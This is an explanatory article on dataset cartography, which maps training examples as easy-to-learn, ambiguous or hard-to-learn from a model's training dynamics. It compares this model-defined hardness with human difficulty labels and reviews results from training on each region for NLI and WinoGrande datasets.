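# Dataset cartography and model-defined hardness of training examples

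## What makes a training example hard, and for whom?

Dataset cartography sorts the examples in a training set by how a machine-learning model behaves on them while it learns. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for English text datasets. It plots each training example as a point on a data map, where the points spread over three regions. Easy-to-learn examples are those the model answers correctly with steady, high probability throughout training. On ambiguous examples, the probability it gives the correct answer keeps changing. On hard-to-learn examples, it seldom gives the answer that the dataset records as correct.

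These names describe one model's behaviour, not necessarily how difficult people find a question. A question that any ten-year-old can answer may be hard-to-learn, and one that defeats most adults may be easy-to-learn. An older way to grade questions is to ask people, or to use a judgment people have already made, such as the school year in which an exam sets the question. Both kinds of grading now guide decisions about what to train models on, often with the same labels, "easy" and "hard".

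### Fine-tuning, gold labels and loss

Most of the experiments start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, each paired with its answer.

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard task of this sort. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes an example with the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." The label is neutral because the woman's costume might not be a fairy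 costume.

The gold label here is neutral. A gold label is the answer the dataset records as correct, though it may be wrong. The person who wrote the hypothesis and four later annotators each chose a label for this pair. Three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, and any label with at least three of the five votes became gold. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs checked this way, and about 2% had no majority. Only about a tenth of the corpus was checked. For the rest, the gold label is the one the writer of the hypothesis had in mind, and some of these are plainly wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues found a training pair labelled entailment in which the premise has a group of men driving a blue car and the hypothesis has one woman driving it. Fine-tuning still pushes the model towards that label.

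A classifier does more than name a label. It spreads probability over all three, so that the umbrella pair might get 0.25 for entailment, 0.60 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction (these figures are invented). Training needs a number for how bad that output is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the gold label:

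loss = −ln p(gold label)

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and rises to 3.00 at a probability of 0.05. Training processes the examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass through the training set is an epoch.

The model's parameters change during training, so the probability it assigns to a pair's gold label differs from epoch to epoch. Over six epochs, the umbrella pair might get 0.40, 0.65, 0.45, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.75. An easier pair from the same corpus, which describes a soccer game with several males playing and has the hypothesis that some men are playing a sport, might reach 0.97 in the first epoch and stay there. These sequences are the examples' training dynamics. A data map reduces each sequence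 to its average (confidence) and its spread (variability). The probabilities here are illustrative, but Swayamdipta and colleagues did train RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model from 2019, on this corpus for six epochs.

The loss does not require a fixed set of three labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned models on written solutions by lowering the same loss over every token (a word or a piece of one). But many different solutions can be correct, so there is no single gold-label probability to follow from epoch to epoch, which makes it harder to apply data maps to models that write out their answers.

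### The datasets that recur

Bowman and colleagues' corpus, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs. Nearly all the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote all the hypotheses, one per label for each premise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) keeps the task but replaces the captions with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including travel guides, telephone conversations and government documents. Its corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs.

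WinoGrande tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank sentences that each have two candidate answers. In one item, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide who had less time to get ready for school. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write 77,000 such questions, kept the 68% that passed a check by three other workers, and ended with 43,972.

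The other three collections resemble school and professional exams. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*), contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from tests for American pupils in grades 3 to 9. MMLU, or Massive Multitask Language Understanding (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*), contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They have no answer options, so a model must produce the number itself.

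### Tests from the same source and from elsewhere

A model can do well on a test for poor reasons, such as relying on word associations. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which the lions ate the zebras because "they" are predators. The model is meant to work out who "they" are, but "predators" appears with "lions" so often that the model can answer from that association alone. If the people who write a dataset repeat such patterns, a model can learn them in training and use them again on test questions by the same writers.

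For this reason researchers use two kinds of test set. An in-distribution test set is sampled from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is collected independently. Accuracy on the two can differ greatly. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI and measured 92.0% accuracy on SNLI's own test set, but 61.8% on NLI Diagnostics, a set of hand-written pairs that use the same three labels and test particular points of word meaning, sentence structure and logic.

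Test data can be out-of-distribution (OOD) to different degrees. Williams and colleagues put only five of MultiNLI's ten genres into the training set, so that they could test on both "matched" genres and "mismatched" ones absent from training. ESIM, a neural model of the time, scored almost as well on the mismatched genres (72.1%) as on the matched ones (72.3%). The same MultiNLI-trained model scored only 60.7% on SNLI's photo captions, where an ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. Whether some kind of training data appears to improve robustness, which usually means OOD accuracy, therefore depends a good deal on the choice of OOD test set.

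### Difficulty for people and hardness for a model

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a question can be hard for people. It may require special training or take longer to answer. People may be less sure of their answers, or equally competent people may disagree while accepting that a right answer exists. Finding the answer reliably may also take a lot of time and effort, as with a scientific experiment.

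Datasets seldom record directly how hard an example is for people, so researchers use human difficulty labels, some of which are ratings and some only proxies. Hase and colleagues use six: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the type of thinking the question requires (ranked from remembering up to evaluating), the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question and the length of the answer. The two length measures involve no human judgement and rest on a guess that longer questions contain more. School grade is also indirect, because it reflects when pupils meet a topic but not how tricky a particular question about it is.

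Model-defined hardness is any difficulty score based on the behaviour of one or more models. In ARC, a simple example, each question has both a grade level, assigned by the examiners who wrote it, and a model-defined label, Easy or Challenge. To assign the second label, Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on all the questions. One searched a huge collection of web text for a sentence matching the question and an answer option. The other measured how often words from the question and words from each option appear near each other. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set. A question about which property of air a barometer measures went into the Easy Set, because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral a person can identify just by looking at it (the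 answer is luster) went into the Challenge Set. No sentence in the collection put it that way, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong options "mass" and "hardness".

The Challenge Set and the Easy Set have similar mixes of grade levels. Questions from grade 8 make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. The widest gap is in grade 7, which accounts for 14.4% of the Challenge Set and 10.7% of the Easy Set. Clark and colleagues explain the similarity by saying that each grade contains a mixture of easy and difficult questions. This is reasonable, but we would also expect similar mixes if the two programs failed for reasons that have little to do with what makes a question hard for pupils.

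Model-defined hardness also depends on which model is used and when. Clark and colleagues measured what was hard for two programs from a 2016 paper. Sakaguchi and colleagues meant their questions to be trivial for people and hard for machines, and in 2019 people scored 94% while the best model reached 79.1%; by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on the same questions, according to the scores collected in *WinoWhat* (2025). Even for one model, hardness depends on how it answers. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away. Anyone reporting a single "hardness for the model" would have to specify which of those conditions applied. Swayamdipta and colleagues define all three of their groups relative to the model that made the map, and note that an example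 may change group when another model makes it.

Human ratings and a model's own probabilities can give very different measures of hardness, as two invented questions show. A child can answer "How many times does the letter e occur in *independence*?" by counting to four. A language model takes in text as tokens that often span several letters, so its input does not show the spelling directly, and it may well put most of its probability on three. Few people without a chemistry degree could answer "Which element has atomic number 72?", but a model whose pretraining text included the periodic table many times may give hafnium a probability close to 1. A researcher who builds an "easy" training set from human ratings would include the letter question and leave out the hafnium question, while one who uses the model's probabilities might do the reverse.

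Real questions also divide this way, though less neatly. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) covers the MMLU answers of 4,272 language models, whose mean accuracy is below 50% on most of the high school mathematics questions.

### Why the choice matters for supervision

People can label easy questions well. Cobbe and colleagues compared workers' answers to the GSM8K problems and estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. This kind of checking requires workers who can solve the problems, and they are scarce for harder material. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a vote among five of them, as used to check labels in SNLI, would not give useful labels. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based on the scores of very strong exam candidates and, where no scores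 existed, educated guesses. Hase and colleagues cite error rates as high as 40% on sufficiently specialised physics problems among people who hold or are studying for a PhD.

Hase and colleagues therefore ask whether labels for the easy questions are enough. A team would fine-tune a model on questions that people can label cheaply and correctly, then use it on the hard ones. They call the model's performance on the hard questions easy-to-hard generalization and treat it as part of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people have trouble judging its output.

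Whether easy examples make useful training data may depend on what "easy" means. If a model already gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.99, its loss is near zero, and training on that example barely changes the parameters. Training only on such easy-to-learn examples may therefore teach the model little. A third-grade science question is easy by human standards, but the model's loss on it may still be large. Swayamdipta and colleagues got worse models from the examples their model was most confident about than from a random sample of the same size. Hase and colleagues, who relied mainly on human labels of difficulty, found that training on easy questions worked nearly as well as training on hard ones. Their study also used far larger models and far fewer training examples, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the definition of "easy" alone.

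The two kinds of score also differ in whether they need labels. Confidence is an average of the probabilities a model gives the gold label, so a question needs a label before anyone can place it on a data map. A teacher can often tell that a question is college-level without knowing the answer, which gives the human definitions an advantage when trustworthy labels are missing. Hase and colleagues do include one model-based measure, which they use to simulate people who cannot label the questions. Models of around 7 billion parameters determine which questions count as hard, and a model of 70 billion is tested on them. Like any such experiment, theirs needs correct answers to score the test, so even the hardest questions in these studies are ones that somebody has already answered.

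## How is a data map computed and read?

Making a data map takes one ordinary fine-tuning run and some bookkeeping, with no further annotation and no second model.

### From a training run to coordinates

Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tune a model on the full training set and, after every epoch, record the probability it gives each example's gold label. The code that Swayamdipta and colleagues released keeps one file per epoch, with three entries for each example: an identifier, the position of the gold label in the list of labels, and the model's logits. Logits are raw scores, one per label, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

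p(gold label) = exp(logit of the gold label) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

Someone who trains with entirely different software can still use the mapping script, as long as the training program writes out these three entries.

After E epochs, each example has a series of E probabilities, p₁ to p_E. Three statistics summarise the series:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [ (p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)² ] / E )

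correctness = (number of epochs in which the gold label is the model's top answer) / E

Variability is the standard deviation of the series. The umbrella pair's six invented probabilities, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, give a confidence of 0.61 and a variability of 0.15. The formula for variability divides by E, whereas the usual sample formula divides by E − 1. This changes every example's value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which examples rank highest.

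Correctness is coarser than confidence, because after six epochs it can take only seven values. Two examples with the same confidence can differ in correctness. After the first epoch, the umbrella pair had a probability of 0.40 on its gold label, neutral. The epoch counts as correct if the model split the other 0.60 into 0.35 and 0.25, because neutral was then its top answer, but as wrong if the split was 0.45 and 0.15.

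Each example's series of probabilities is short, with one value per epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained for six epochs on SNLI and WinoGrande, and for five on MultiNLI and QNLI, a set of 104,744 pairs in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They included the first epoch, reasoning that in a large dataset it already contains many steps of training. With their batch sizes, one epoch is about 5,700 batches for SNLI but only about 630 for WinoGrande. An SNLI example that the model learns within the first thousand batches may well have the same record as one it learns just before the end of the epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues mention that recording the probabilities every few steps instead might be more efficient, provided one leaves out the first few steps, before training has settled.

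### Four examples on the map

Suppose a dataset has questions with two answer options, and a model trains on it for six epochs. The table has four invented examples.

| Example | Gold-label probability after epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 6/6 |
| B | 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.85, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 3/6 |
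| C | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0/6 |
| D | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 4/6 |

On a data map, the horizontal axis shows variability, the vertical axis shows confidence, and the colour of a point shows its correctness. Example A lands in the top left corner, the easy-to-learn region, and example C in the bottom left corner, the hard-to-learn region. Examples B and D lie further to the right, in the high-variability region called ambiguous. In the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, the easy-to-learn region has the most examples.

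On a data map, "confidence" counts only the probability the model gives the gold label. C therefore has low confidence, even though the model is very confident in the everyday sense, giving the wrong option a probability of about 0.95 in every epoch. Either a difficult question or a wrong gold label could produce this low value.

"Ambiguous" fits B well because the model gets B wrong, then right, then wrong again, and after six epochs it is still unclear what it would answer after a seventh. The term fits D less well, even though D's variability is well above B's. The model gets D wrong in the first two epochs and right in the third, and from then on the probability only goes up.

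This happens because a standard deviation measures how far values lie from their mean, regardless of their order. If D's probabilities had come in the order 0.97, 0.10, 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60, the model would have switched its answer four times in six epochs, but D would be at the same point on the map. So the ambiguous region can contain both examples that the model learned late and steadily and examples on which it kept changing its answer, and the two coordinates cannot separate them.

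There is some evidence that real maps do mix them. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) grouped training examples by their sequence of right and wrong answers over ten epochs, then looked at where each group fell on a data map. Under this scheme, B would be "forgettable", because the model gets it right, then wrong, then right again. D would be "early-learned", because the model first gets it right by epoch 5 and never gets it wrong after that. On the map for a Persian dataset for classifying the intent of user requests, forgettable examples appear in all three regions, with more in the ambiguous one. Early-learned examples stretch from the ambiguous region into the easy-to-learn one. Late-learned examples, which the model first gets right after epoch 5, are spread over the hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions.

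This map is harder to compare with the original ones because Vassef and colleagues describe confidence as the average of the model's highest probability, whichever label it falls on. By that definition, C would have a confidence of 0.95 and would land next to A. But the examples their model never learned are mostly in the hard-to-learn corner. Either the model gave no intent a high probability on those examples, or the plot actually uses the gold-label probability.

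### Why the points form an arch

The points on a data map reach furthest to the right at middling confidence, and the cloud narrows towards the left edge at the top and bottom. This shape follows from arithmetic, so it would appear with any model and any dataset.

Every probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The average of the squared probabilities is therefore never larger than the average of the probabilities, which is the confidence. The variance of a series is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. It follows that variability² can be at most confidence − confidence², or in other words:

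variability ≤ √( confidence × (1 − confidence) )

The upper limit on variability is highest when confidence is 0.5, where variability can reach 0.5. The limit is 0.30 at a confidence of 0.90 and 0.17 at 0.97. If both axes have the same scale, the limit traces a half-circle with a radius of 0.5, centred on the left edge of the map at a confidence of 0.5.

An example sits exactly on the half-circle only if the model gives its label a probability of 0 or 1 in every epoch. Examples near the outer edge of the arch are therefore those whose label gets a probability close to 0 in some epochs and close to 1 in others. D is fairly close to this edge, with a variability of 0.36 against a limit of 0.49. B has the same limit, but its variability is less than half of that, because the model often gives B's label an intermediate probability, such as 0.40 or 0.45.

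So there are two ways in which a model can fail to settle on an example. *Data-IQ*, a study of patient records by Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), separates them with an identity:

confidence × (1 − confidence) = variability² + average of p × (1 − p)

To see where this comes from, suppose someone picks an epoch at random and draws an answer from the model's probabilities in that epoch. The left-hand side is the variance of whether that answer is right. Part of it comes from differences between epochs, which is the variability² term, and the rest comes from the model's uncertainty within each epoch. For B, the total of 0.24 splits into 0.05 between epochs and 0.19 within them. D has the same total, but it splits into 0.13 and 0.11. D is therefore the more ambiguous of the two by variability, and B is by the within-epoch term.

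Seedat and colleagues argue that the within-epoch term is the better measure, using an example whose gold-label probability is 0.5 in every epoch. The example seems ambiguous because the model's prediction is always uncertain, but a data map does not count it as ambiguous because its variability is zero. It would sit halfway up the left edge, outside all three regions. Its within-epoch term is 0.25, the highest possible value. The failure to count such examples as ambiguous is a gap in the original scheme, though its importance depends on how many of them a dataset contains.

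### Regions without borders

Swayamdipta and colleagues set no fixed borders between the three regions, so an example need not belong to exactly one. To choose a training subset, they rank the whole dataset by confidence or variability and take as many examples as they want from one end. In their released code, the hard-to-learn subset contains the examples with the lowest confidence, the easy-to-learn subset contains those with the highest confidence, and the ambiguous subset contains those with the highest variability.

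The easy-to-learn ranking thus ignores variability. This does no harm near the top, since an example with a confidence of 0.97 cannot have high variability, but it matters further down. Ranking the four invented examples by confidence gives the order A, D, B, C. If each subset has to contain half of the dataset, the easy-to-learn subset is A and D, the hard-to-learn subset is C and B, and the ambiguous subset is D and B, so both ambiguous examples also belong to another subset.

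What "hard-to-learn" means also depends on the size of the subset. If a model quickly learns and retains nine out of ten examples in a dataset, a "hard-to-learn" subset containing a third of the dataset will consist mostly of examples the model learned easily. Anyone comparing models trained on different regions therefore needs to know the subset sizes.

Seedat and colleagues use thresholds instead of rankings. An example is Easy if its confidence is at or above an upper threshold and its within-epoch term is below the training set's median. It is Hard if its confidence is at or below a lower threshold and its within-epoch term is below the same median. All other examples are Ambiguous. Each example gets exactly one group, but that group still depends on the rest of the dataset because of the median. Taken literally, the rule makes at least half of any training set Ambiguous, however simple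 the task is. Yet Seedat and colleagues also report synthetic patient datasets in which up to 70% of the examples are Easy. That is impossible if the median comes from the same data, so they presumably used a different cutoff in that experiment.

### How much the coordinates depend on the run

Fine-tuning runs with different random seeds produce somewhat different models and data maps, even on the same data, partly because the seed determines the order in which the model receives the examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained with five seeds on WinoGrande and found correlations of 0.75 or more between the runs' training dynamics, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

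A correlation of 0.75 is high enough for the general picture of a dataset to survive a change of seed, but it is less reassuring for single examples. If the scores of two runs followed bell curves with this correlation, the top thirds of the two runs would share a little over two thirds of their members, compared with one third by chance. Real variability scores do not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a good number of examples near the edge of a subset are there because of the seed.

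Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the variability of WinoGrande examples when training stopped early correlated highly with their variability in a run that trained until the model converged. They conclude that a good approximation of the map does not require training to convergence, though their own maps use runs that had converged.

Points can move on the map even when the correlation is high. After three epochs, D has a confidence of 0.30 and a variability of 0.22, and B has 0.48 and 0.19. After six epochs, D's confidence has risen to 0.62 and its variability to 0.36. If training went on for four more epochs with D at 0.98 each time, D would have a confidence of 0.76 and a variability of 0.33, and would be moving towards the easy-to-learn corner. The order of the four examples by variability (D, B, A, C) is the same after three epochs as after six, and a correlation measures this sort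 of agreement. But a variability of 0.3 in a three-epoch run is not equivalent to 0.3 in a ten-epoch run, so it would be a mistake to apply the same cut-off to both.

### How much they depend on the model

Swayamdipta and colleagues also drew maps with BERT, an earlier pretrained model of the same general type as RoBERTa-large. They used ESIM and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which receives the words of a text without their order. The same item can fall in different regions on these maps.

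This could happen with the bag-of-words model. For example, the premise "A dog chases a man through a park" can be paired with two hypotheses, "A dog chases a man" (entailment) and "A man chases a dog" (contradiction). Without word order the two pairs are identical, so the model must give them the same label probabilities. Because those probabilities sum to 1, the two gold-label probabilities add up to at most 1 in every epoch, and the pairs can never both be easy-to-learn. If nothing else in the data favored either label, the model would minimize its loss by giving entailment and contradiction 0.5 each, and both pairs would settle halfway up the left edge of the map. A model that uses word order properly could give both gold labels 0.99.

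Seedat and colleagues call variability² epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's parameters and which more data can reduce. They call the within-epoch term, their own measure, aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data and which only better features can reduce. A bag-of-words model would give the dog and man examples the maximum aleatoric score of 0.25, although anybody can tell the two hypotheses apart. This uncertainty comes from what the model can represent, and replacing the model would remove it. However, the claim Seedat and colleagues make for their measure concerns models that perform about equally well on the same table of features, which a bag-of-words model and RoBERTa-large do not.

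For models that do perform about equally well, their evidence favours the within-epoch term. They trained several models on each of four medical datasets and measured how well the models agreed on the ranking of the examples. On all four, the models agreed more when ranking by the within-epoch term than by variability or several other scores. On a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, they compared a neural network with three widely used programs that build predictions from many small decision trees. The four models' data maps looked very different from one another, but their plots with the within-epoch term on the horizontal axis looked much alike.

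Some of that agreement probably follows from the identity, in which the within-epoch term equals confidence × (1 − confidence) minus variability². Where variability is small, the term depends almost entirely on confidence, so a plot of one against the other has to follow a curve. Seedat and colleagues find that their points always form a bell shape. Two models with similar confidence values will therefore almost automatically have similar values for this term. Variability carries more information of its own, so it is less surprising that models differ on it. The result is still a warning against treating a data map as a description of the dataset, because on these medical records two models with the same accuracy could differ on which patients were ambiguous.

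### Variability and other measures of uncertainty

An older method measures how unsure a neural network is about an example without a record of training. It uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. If one leaves dropout on after training and runs the same example through the network many times, the probabilities differ a little each time, and their spread is an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

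Swayamdipta and colleagues compared dropout-based scores with those from training dynamics and found correlations of about 0.45 and 0.39. The two approaches are therefore related, but neither could replace the other. Example D suggests one reason. By the sixth epoch the model gives D's gold label a probability of 0.97, and switching off a few units in the finished network would probably not change that much. D still has the highest variability of the four examples, because the model had the answer wrong in two early epochs. B has lower variability, even though it is still liable to change. Dropout, or just the probabilities from the last epoch, would be a better guide to what a finished model is still unsure about.

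## What happens when a model is trained on one region only?

Swayamdipta and colleagues also used their data maps to choose training data. After mapping a dataset, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained RoBERTa-large on a third of the examples and tested it on questions from the same source and from other sources. If one region matters more for learning, a model trained only on that region should beat one trained on a random third.

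### The competing subsets

Every subset contained 33% of the training set, so differences in results could not come from the amount of data. Each subset had about 13,300 examples for WinoGrande, 35,000 for QNLI, 130,000 for MultiNLI and 181,000 for SNLI. Swayamdipta and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each subset and trained on it with three random seeds.

The main subsets were the easy-to-learn, hard-to-learn and ambiguous thirds. Others contained the examples with the highest or lowest correctness, or the lowest variability. The low-variability subset contained both easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn examples, because the model's predictions on both change little during training.

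For WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues added four methods from earlier work. One, forgetting, keeps examples that the model gets right at some point in training and later gets wrong. Two more come from active learning, methods for deciding which unlabelled examples are worth paying people to label. Both start from a model trained on a small labelled sample. The "uncertainty" version picks the examples on which this model is least confident, and the "greedy" version picks examples that lie far apart in the model's internal representation.

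The last method is AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues developed when they built WinoGrande. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) extended it to other datasets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and scores each example by how often the classifiers that did not train on it predict its label correctly. It then removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process until few predictable ones remain or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

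The active-learning methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Their starting model was trained on a random 1% of WinoGrande, about 400 questions, and in a separate experiment RoBERTa-large failed to learn the task from a random subset of that size. The model that picked the examples was therefore probably not much better than guessing.

### Results on WinoGrande

The OOD test for WinoGrande was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a smaller set of expert-written pronoun puzzles that WinoGrande imitates. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three seeds.

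| Training data | WinoGrande validation (%) | WSC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.1 |
| Random third | 73.3 ± 1.3 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| Highest confidence (easy-to-learn) | 69.4 ± 0.5 | 83.9 ± 0.5 |
| Highest correctness | 70.8 ± 0.6 | 84.1 ± 0.4 |
| Lowest variability | 70.1 ± 1.0 | 83.7 ± 1.4 |
| Forgetting | 75.5 ± 1.3 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
| Active learning, uncertainty | 75.7 ± 0.8 | 85.7 ± 0.8 |
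| Active learning, greedy | 74.2 ± 0.4 | 86.5 ± 0.5 |
| AFLite | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| Lowest correctness | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| Lowest confidence (hard-to-learn) | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 0.7 |
| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 ± 0.4 | 87.6 ± 0.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best WSC accuracy, 1.6 points above training on the full set. On WinoGrande's own validation questions, it came within a point of the full set, while a random third scored 6.4 points below it. The easy-to-learn third did worse than the random third on both tests. The forgetting subset did worse than the random third on WSC but 2.2 points better on the validation questions, so Swayamdipta and colleagues' statement that it underperformed the random third is true only for WSC.

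The scores in the validation column come from questions that are not a random sample of WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues put only questions that passed the AFLite filter into the validation and test sets. The training set has about 9,000 questions that passed and about 31,000 that AFLite removed as too predictable. A subset without the easy questions therefore resembles the validation set more closely than a random subset does, which may account for some of the 5.4-point gap between the ambiguous and random thirds. The filtering also explains why the models score higher on the OOD test, which is supposed to be harder, than on the in-distribution one.

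### Results on the other three datasets

The out-of-distribution test was NLI Diagnostics for SNLI and MultiNLI, and Adversarial SQuAD for QNLI. Adversarial SQuAD consists of reading-comprehension passages with an added sentence meant to mislead the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues reported the best of three runs for SNLI and MultiNLI, but the average of three for QNLI.

| Training set | Test set | Test examples | All data (%) | Random third (%) | Hard-to-learn third (%) | Ambiguous third (%) |
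|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI test | 9,825 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 1,105 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | Matched genres | 9,816 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| MultiNLI | Mismatched genres | 9,833 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 1,105 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI | QNLI validation | 5,464 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
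| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 5,324 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The in-distribution differences are small. Training on a random third of SNLI comes within a point of training on the full dataset, so a more careful selection has little room to improve the result. This suggests that much of SNLI is redundant for a model like RoBERTa-large.

On the OOD tests, models trained on the ambiguous third beat those trained on the full dataset by 1.7 points for SNLI, 1.9 for MultiNLI and 2.2 for QNLI. The gain on WSC was similar, at 1.6 points. Swayamdipta and colleagues conclude that ambiguous examples contribute the most to OOD generalization.

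The overall claim is stated without an exception for MultiNLI's mismatched genres, which are absent from MultiNLI's training set. Swayamdipta and colleagues group them with the in-distribution results because the scores are so close to those on the matched genres. Training on the ambiguous third gave a score of 89.3% on this test, 0.8 points below training on the full dataset and about the same as training on the random third. The test has nine times as many examples as NLI Diagnostics, so the statistical evidence is stronger for this loss than for the gain there.

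### Too few ambiguous examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether smaller, more ambiguous subsets work better per example by training on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. The subsets of 25% and above gave high accuracy on both tests. At 17% and below, the model did no better than chance, and retraining with other random seeds did not help.

Dataset size cannot fully explain the failure, although large models often fail to train on small datasets. Random subsets of the same sizes did train the model, with accuracy falling as the subsets shrank, and failed only at 1%. The 17% subset has nearly 6,900 questions, while Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 2,558 randomly chosen questions and got 67.6% on WinoGrande's test set.

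BERT and RoBERTa also stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 training questions that survived AFLite. Those questions make up about 23% of the training set, between the 17% at which ambiguous subsets failed and the 25% at which they worked.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then replaced some of the most ambiguous 17% with easy-to-learn examples. Replacing a tenth of the subset, roughly 700 questions, was enough for the model to learn, and its validation accuracy was higher than that of the model trained on a random 17%. Accuracy declined again when they replaced more, up to half the subset.

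One possible reason a few hundred easy questions make such a difference is that WinoGrande's questions were written in pairs, in which changing a word or two reverses the answer. If a model cannot yet tell the two versions apart, training on one pushes it towards the first answer and training on the other pushes it back. The loss then stays around 0.69, the value for a model that gives each of the two options equal probability. Easy questions push more consistently in one direction, which might help the model start learning.

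Another possible reason is that the ambiguous questions were identified in a training run that also included all the easy ones. Example D in the last section had a gold-label probability of 0.10 after the first epoch and 0.97 after the sixth. The model may have needed to learn from easier questions before it could learn D, and a training set of only ambiguous questions leaves those out. Both explanations fit the results, though neither experiment was designed to test them.

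In the replacement experiment, the mixtures of ambiguous and easy-to-learn questions only matched the random 17% on WSC or did worse, even where the ambiguous questions gave better accuracy on WinoGrande. The out-of-distribution gain on WSC from training on a third of the data therefore does not carry over to a sixth of it, at least once the subset has enough easy questions for the model to train.

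### How strong is the evidence for robustness?

The WSC test has 424 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is about seven questions. Any accuracy measured on a sample of questions has a sampling error, which for a test of n questions is roughly

standard error = √( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n )

An accuracy of 0.86 on WSC's 424 questions has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is about the size of the gain. Across the twelve training sets in the table, WSC accuracy varies by only 3.9 points, or about 17 questions.

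That calculation slightly understates the strength of the result, because both models answered the same questions. The comparison depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 21 of these, and the model trained on ambiguous examples is right on 14 and the other on 7. If each of the 21 were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time. If there were only seven such questions and the first model were right on all of them, the probability would be under 2%. The average accuracies are compatible with both cases, but models trained on different data usually differ on more than a handful of questions.

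The standard deviations in the table are 0.6 points for the ambiguous third and 0.1 for the full dataset, so the gain would probably appear again if someone repeated the training and tested on the same 424 questions. They don't show whether it would appear on 424 other questions of the same kind.

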